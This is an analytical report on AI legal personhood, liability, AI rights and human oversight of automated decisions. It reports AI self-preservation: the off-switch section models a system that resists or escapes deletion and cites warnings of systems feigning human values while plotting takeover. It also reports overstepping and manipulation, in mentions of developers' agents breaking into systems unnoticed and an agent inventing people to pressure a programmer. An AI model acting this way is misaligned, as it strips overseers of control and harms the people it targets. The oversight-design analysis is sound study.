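Zucca thinks that limited liability could still work if courts added together the liability of companies under common control, and if developers had to pay for harm from defects in their models and hold capital to cover it. The argument is therefore against granting limited liability without such conditions, rather than against AI-run companies as such. For Delaware, it makes the meaning of "enough capital" the most important detail in the draft. The owner in the last row of the table has done her duty if the phrase means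 enough to pay the timber bills, but if it means enough to pay for the accident, she has not and may lose her protection.

### Natural personhood for machines

Arguments about natural personhood are less urgent, because hardly anyone serious in the debate thinks present systems qualify. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that human-like rights require a consciousness that can ground personhood, and that today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built. They add that even a conscious system might have the wrong kind of consciousness, and that this problem gets worse as developers run AI in swarms.

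An ordinary chatbot illustrates the swarm problem. A model holding a million conversations at once could be one person, a million people, or a new person each time somebody starts a chat. The law has to settle which, because a promise binds whoever made it and a victim has to know whom to blame. Alexander and Simon, who are much more sympathetic to AI rights, make nearly the same point. They suggest that natural personhood might require reasoning, autonomy, a lasting identity and perhaps the capacity to feel, as well as a reliable tendency to act morally and keep promises. A robot whose only memory is inside its own body might meet the identity condition more easily than a chatbot.

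Hoel and Aguirre's condition would be hard to apply in court. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that experiments alone can never settle whether a machine is conscious, because somebody has to interpret the results. They see the debate about AI consciousness as a proxy for one about legal protection. Birhane and colleagues would not need the experiments, since they think machines are not the kind of thing that can have or lack rights.

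Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, directs his objections at Anthropic rather than at Milei. In an essay that Mint published as *Microsoft AI CEO*, he says that the law is based on an inner life and involves examining motive, intention and judgment. This fairly describes a murder trial but not company law, under which a shelf company with no inner life can own property. His argument therefore counts against natural personhood but not against Delaware's proposal.

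Suleyman also fears the consequences of having very large numbers of AI systems. He quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill's prediction that, a few years after people create the first AI systems with morally important interests, those interests would together outweigh humanity's. This is a good reason to follow Suleyman's recommendation not to create such systems, but not a good reason to think they would lack rights once they existed.

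Supporters of AI rights often reply with a comparison to slavery. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a company's ownership of an AI system does not disprove the system's personhood, just as owning a slave did not disprove the slave's. *Tool or Colleague?*, which opposes personhood for AI, notes that even Lawrence Solum, who wrote an early article on the subject, found this comparison tempting before rejecting it. The comparison does show that being owned does not rule out personhood. But enslaved people plainly had interests, as their owners could see, and it is disputed whether AI systems have any.

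A system might also deserve some protection without being a legal person. Many countries forbid cruelty to animals and still treat them as property. Anthropic only had to change its own rules to ban its customers from abusing its models.

### Rights and the off-switch

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems basic private-law rights, such as the rights to make contracts and own property, to keep humans safe. They expect human-level AI to have goals that conflict with people's, which would put the two sides in a contest that could turn violent.

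Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace without trade is worth 3 to each side, that striking first against a peaceful opponent is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and that a mutual attack is worth 1 to each. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If enforceable contracts let the two sides trade, and trade adds 3 to the value of peace for each, peace is worth 6, and neither side gains by striking first if it expects the other to keep the peace. But the gains from trade have to last, and they would shrink if AI systems came to need little from people, as predicted in the argument about gradual disempowerment.

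Many safety researchers worry that rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. This is not a problem for companies, because the state can already dissolve them. Alexander and Simon therefore consider the hardest case, a future AI system that the law recognises as a natural person with a right to continue existing, though they do not recommend building one.

Their answer depends on the fact that an AI system, unlike a person, can be stopped for months and restarted unharmed. A computer can save the system's weights, the numbers that training produced, along with its current state, and resume later. Deletion would violate the right to exist, but suspension would only restrict the system's liberty, and the law restricts human liberty fairly often, for example through quarantine or compulsory psychiatric care.

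American courts decide how much procedure such a restriction needs by weighing what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and whether further safeguards would prevent it, and what the government needs to protect. A suspended system loses less than a prisoner does, because it is not confined to a cell and does not age, while the public might lose many lives. So Alexander and Simon think the law would allow the authorities to suspend a system first and hold the hearing afterwards.

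In this scheme, a trusted AI without rights of its own monitors an AI system for signs of danger and suspends it if they appear. A board of people and AI persons then reviews the case, and an agent the system chose in advance represents it. The government must justify the suspension again at regular intervals, because a permanent suspension amounts to deletion.

Alexander and Simon also think that a credible promise of revival would make systems less likely to resist. Suppose a system values its future at 100 and has a 30% chance of escaping if it resists, but will be deleted if it fails. Resisting is worth 30 to it and accepting deletion is worth nothing, so it resists. If it can instead accept suspension with an 80% chance of revival, accepting is worth 80. This calculation applies only to a system that believes the promise and can wait. Revival months later would be worth nothing to a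 purchasing assistant whose only goal is to get timber by Friday.

This is a good answer to the claim that rights and an off-switch are legally incompatible, but it is less convincing as a working system of justice. Alexander and Simon concede that detaining AI persons based on a prediction would be controversial, as it is with people. Also, if 100,000 copies of one model had the same dangerous fault, the board could give each its own hearing, which would take years, or judge them all together, which would hardly treat them as separate persons. Some of the board's AI members might also run on the same model.

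Compatibility also depends on which rights the law grants. *Against Coercion* calls for AI systems to have a right to protection from any outside interference they have not consented to. People would then need a system's consent to switch it off, which would defeat much of the purpose of an off-switch. The paper warns that systems without such rights will pretend to share human values while they plot a takeover. But a system whose aims conflicted with ours might do that with or without rights, and the rights would make it harder to stop.

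### Would legal standing make people believe in machine intentions?

Giving an AI system a registered name, a bank account and access to the courts might lead people to think that it wants things. According to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), Suleyman has a related worry that models trained on documents about their possible inner life will talk about it more, and that this will persuade users, and perhaps the models themselves, that they have one. His concern is with training, however, and incorporating an AIC would not itself train a model.

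The evidence on how legal personhood would affect people's views of AI systems is indirect. In 2015, Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier found that people see companies as able to think but not to feel, so they get angry at a company that does harm but feel little sympathy for one that suffers it. People might likewise talk a lot about an AI-run company's intentions and show little concern for its feelings. But companies employ people who do have intentions, and the study did not test whether legal status caused these views. The Corion experiments varied how independent an AI assistant seemed, but not its legal status. Opinion polls measure whether people think AI should have rights, not how legal status would change their view of it.

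A researcher could test the idea fairly cheaply. Participants would all read the same account of an AI agent that buys timber and cheats a supplier, but half would be told that the agent works for a firm and half that it runs a registered company of its own. They would then be asked what the agent intended and how much its human owner should pay. The question about payment matters because the owner could benefit if people believe the machine has a mind. Andrzej Porębski, who studies AI and law at the Jagiellonian University in Poland, warns in Prensa Libre's *Por qué creer que la IA tiene conciencia y sentimientos* that companies will say, in effect, "it isn't us, it's the AI".

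If AICs became common and unremarkable, though, their customers might think about machine intentions less than they do now. People deal with companies every day without wondering what goes on inside them, and a supplier with an unpaid invoice mostly wants to know where to send the claim.

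## Keeping delegated decisions under human authority

If a furniture firm's AI assistant places an order with a sawmill, the sawmill can already seek payment from the firm, even if nobody there knew about the order. Courts can hold the firm liable without calling the assistant a person or asking what it intended. Decisions about people, such as rejecting a job applicant, are harder because the applicant may want somebody to reconsider the decision as well as somebody to sue.

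### How existing law treats a machine's decision

Under the law of agency, a buyer who orders timber for her employer commits the employer to paying for it. Only a person can be an agent in this sense, so an AI assistant does not qualify. But the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, lets programs form a binding contract even if no human reviewed it. Its official comments describe a program as its user's tool, much as the amplifier picture does, but also mention the possibility of programs that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically".

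Some contract disputes depend on what one side knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold a cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. Singapore's highest court considered what the programmer knew and found no proof that he expected anyone to pay such a price by mistake, so the exchange should not have cancelled the trades. This approach suits a program with fixed rules, but nobody writes the rule a language model uses to pick a supplier. A court would instead have to look at the firm's instructions, its tests, and any warnings the firm received.

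Neither rule helps the rejected job applicant, who has no contract. In the EU, she can turn to *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that such decisions are lawful only with the person's express consent, when a contract makes them necessary, or when legislation authorises them. If the decision relies on consent or a contract, she can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

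The word "solely" gives employers a reason to add a person who approves whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The test in British law is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* shows that applying it must include considering how far the decision relied on profiling.

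The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati (2026), in *How Europe's Digital Omnibus Could Gut Privacy Protections*, object that companies could then call automation "necessary" even when a human could decide. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise among member states appeared to drop the change. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the governments agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the present wording applies for now.

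According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that a human overseer can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse their output, and stop them. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though governments can exempt the police and border authorities.

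A July 2026 EU amendment (EUR-Lex) postpones these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore install recruitment software in November 2027 and use it for years without having to meet these duties. They would probably never apply to the assistant that buys timber.

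Victims can also claim compensation from a careless user and sometimes from the developer. A new EU directive on defective products covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless, and courts can ease the burden of proof when the technology is too complex. The directive covers injuries, lost data and damaged property, for example from a fire started by an AI-controlled heater. It excludes purely financial losses, such as those of a customer whom a chatbot misinformed about a price.

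### The airline that disowned its chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not refund the difference.

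In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the argument remarkable and said that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He wrote that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages.

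The argument should have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because employers are generally liable for what their staff carelessly tell customers. The decision therefore does not depend on any view about the chatbot's mind. It also has limited authority, since it came from a small-claims tribunal, which, as Business Law Today points out, is not a court. Moffatt had no lawyer, and the airline neither explained its argument nor produced the contract terms it relied on. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools. The ruling leaves open what happens when a thoroughly tested chatbot still misleads someone. The company might not be negligent, and the customer might have to bear the loss.

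### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Both European laws rely on a person who can step in. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that required such oversight and concluded in 2022 that people are largely unable to provide it.

Michigan's experience supports him. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state later found that well over 80% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those in which staff had played some part. Staff may have seen different kinds of cases, so the figures do not show how many errors staff prevented, but staff clearly missed many.

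Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who took calls about child abuse and neglect saw a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The staff could compare the score with the call itself and other records. A manager who sees only the assistant's own summary of three sawmills has no other information to compare it with.

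Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. As a machine improves, its reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, as well as having to check more decisions for each error they catch. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on an effective altruism forum, similarly argues that accurate systems win users' trust and that trusting users notice fewer failures. Article 14 names automation bias, so the post goes too far in claiming that the article does not acknowledge such problems. But asking overseers to "remain aware" of a bias may not do much to reduce it.

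In 2000, Linda Skitka's team used a simulated cockpit to test whether training about automation bias or working in pairs would reduce errors. The training made students less likely to follow the computer's wrong instructions, but no better at noticing events it had failed to flag. Working in pairs helped with neither. The EU's rule for two reviewers may work better, because they have to check separately. In another of the team's experiments, students made fewer of these errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance.

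Oversight is more likely to be real if the reviewer has information that does not come from the machine, enough time, the authority to refuse, and a reason to care whether she is right. A firm can also test whether a reviewer catches errors. Airports test their screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The furniture firm could slip 20 bad orders a month into the manager's queue and block any she approved before they reached a sawmill. If she stopped only four, her approval would be close to a formality. Counting how often she rejects real orders would be less informative, because a manager who rejects none may be inattentive or may have a good assistant.

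### Six proposals and their costs

Naming a responsible human is meant to prevent harms that nobody answers for. iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?*, a legal commentary on Argentina's automated companies, argues that a victim needs somebody to claim against more than they need an explanation of the algorithm. It recommends naming a person responsible for every important decision. British banks already assign areas of responsibility to senior managers. After a failed computer migration locked TSB's customers out of their accounts in 2018, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for poor supervision of outsourced work.

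That manager had real power over the project. If a firm names a junior employee who cannot stop the software, it has only chosen in advance whom to blame, as happened in part to Uber's safety driver. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that how closely an overseer followed the instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. This could teach overseers to follow the procedure even when they think they should stop the system. Overseeing a system properly takes a good deal of a senior person's time. She may also refuse to sign for a system she cannot check, which slows delegation but is a large part of the benefit.

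Registration would help when nobody knows whose agent did the damage. Each agent that trades or sends messages could carry an identifier linked to its owner, much as a car carries a number plate, without gaining any legal standing. With identifiers, Hugging Face might have learned sooner that the intruders were OpenAI's agents. But criminals would leave the identifier off. An agent that invents several people to put pressure on a programmer, as one did in the AISI tests, could also use a stolen identity. Registration would work better if banks and websites refused unidentified agents, though this would burden hobbyists and make it easier to track what everyone's software does.

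A shopkeeper who wants to contest a refusal needs a record of what the system did, what information, instructions and permissions it had, and who could have stopped it. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging among the duties that the EU has postponed. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, warns that violations become harder to prove, particularly for workers, when companies have to document less.

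Records do little good if nobody reads them. OpenAI's agents left thousands of messages, yet the company noticed the attack only after it was over. A log of a model's actions and inputs is more trustworthy than the model's written reasons, which may be incomplete. Storing logs costs little, but reviewing them is expensive, and detailed logs can expose customers' private information. They can also help a victim sue the firm, so a firm has some reason to log less unless it is required to keep more detail.

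Lawmakers can also forbid some delegations. This makes most sense where a mistake is irreversible or gives one person too much power. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A ban fails if officials can call the machine's decision a recommendation and then always follow it. A ban also gives up whatever the machine would have done better, which could be a lot in cancer screening and very little in the use of nuclear weapons. Spending limits are a milder restriction. If an AI assistant can spend at most £500 without approval, one bad order does less damage, provided the firm also stops it from splitting a £9,000 purchase into 18 parts.

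Compulsory insurance could compensate victims whom nobody could otherwise afford to pay, and it could also make owners more careful. The AI-run chemical company, whose expected harm was £100,000 a year, would pay a premium of about that much, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. If the insurer could confirm that the owner had carried out the £20,000 safety check, the premium would fall close to zero, and she would save about £80,000 a year after paying for the check. If the insurer could not tell, it would charge her the same either way, and she would have no financial reason to run the check. Besides the problem of shared models, insurers have little experience of AI agents on which to base prices. Because of such uncertainty, some American insurers have sought to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A compulsory scheme might therefore need a public fund behind it, and high premiums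 would favour large companies over new ones.

A right to have a decision reversed helps even if nobody was at fault. It also makes widespread delegation easier to undo, as long as the institution keeps people who can make the decision themselves. But the person harmed has to know that a machine decided, find the time to complain, and persuade a reviewer who may defer to the same machine. Some decisions cannot be undone, and undoing others harms people who relied on them, as the dispute over the cryptocurrency trades showed. Delaying a decision is sometimes better than reversing it. If the firm held the assistant's large orders for a day, it could cancel one without breaking a promise to a sawmill, though it would miss some good prices.

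### What large companies say about the risks

Firms could adopt most of these measures without waiting for a law. In *Unmitigated*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for public evidence of whether the largest firms acknowledge the risks. They collected 539 documents, mostly in early 2026, for the world's 100 most valuable listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model sorted the relevant passages by risk, and people checked its classifications. Of the top 100 companies, 96 used AI in their operations or products, but 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Among the top 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a margin of about eight points either way.

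| Risk | Acknowledged by the top 100 | Estimate for the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Decisions that are hard to explain | 19% | 7.3% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |
| AI acting against human goals | 2% | 0.2% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% |

Hardly any of these companies publicly mention the risk of handing key decisions to AI, which is part of "loss of human agency". The companies that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it. Among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged the risk of systems that act against human goals.

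A company's statements are a poor guide to how well it supervises its software, because it may supervise well without saying so, or say a lot and supervise poorly. Although 71 of the top 100 companies reported some protective measure, they rarely gave enough detail for Saeri and colleagues to link it to a particular risk. The researchers emailed 173 companies to ask for corrections or missing documents, and only 16 replied.

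Evidence of actual practice tends to appear after something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the sample because they are not publicly traded, but their incident reports contain details that the corporate documents lack. The reports show, for instance, that neither company noticed its models' break-ins as they happened. Both companies had published extensive safety policies, but outsiders could not learn from them how quickly anyone would notice a failure.

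Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which risks they face and which measures address each one. They cite research finding that after Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. But good supervision is harder to measure than emissions, and a rule that asked only for descriptions might produce longer descriptions without improving supervision. Requiring companies to publish how many planted errors their reviewers caught and how long it took to stop a misbehaving system would be more useful.

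### Rules about how AI presents itself

Other proposals would change how a system appears to its users, but not its powers. In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argued that companies should not build AI that seems conscious or encourage people to think it is. He wants systems that do not claim to feel shame or jealousy, or to want to go on living. He also suggests building in moments that break the illusion of consciousness. A companion app that followed his advice could not tell users that it would be sad to see them leave.

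Suleyman's rule would remove a dishonest way of keeping customers, and most users would lose little. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo proposed in 2025 that a system should instead prompt emotional reactions that fit its actual capacities and moral status. The two proposals have largely the same implications for a system that feels nothing. But if a future system could suffer, Suleyman's rule would hide that capacity from users, and training the system to deny any feelings would make its reports useless as evidence.

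Disclosure duties are more modest. The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious, and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. California requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be children, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human. Such notices prevent simple deception but are less likely to prevent attachment, since Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program. A notice that a system is AI also leaves out whether it can only answer questions or can also spend the user's money.

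That omission is the basis of a practical objection to hiding agent-like behaviour. If a company made its purchasing assistant look like a spreadsheet, staff might not realise that it changes its plans, works around obstacles and contacts suppliers overnight, and would then watch it too little. Suleyman's proposal targets signs of consciousness, so it does not require such a disguise, but a company could easily go further and remove every sign that the software acts on its own. The assistant's screen could instead show that it has placed 14 orders since Friday, dropped one supplier, and can spend another £6,200 without approval.

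Even an honest report like this could lead people to credit the software with feelings, as the Corion experiments suggest happens when people learn that an assistant is independent. But the descriptions in those experiments presented Corion as "deciding" to read about the wind. A plain list of orders and spending limits might warn people about what the software can do without suggesting so strongly that it has feelings. Researchers could test this by showing each kind of description to a different group.
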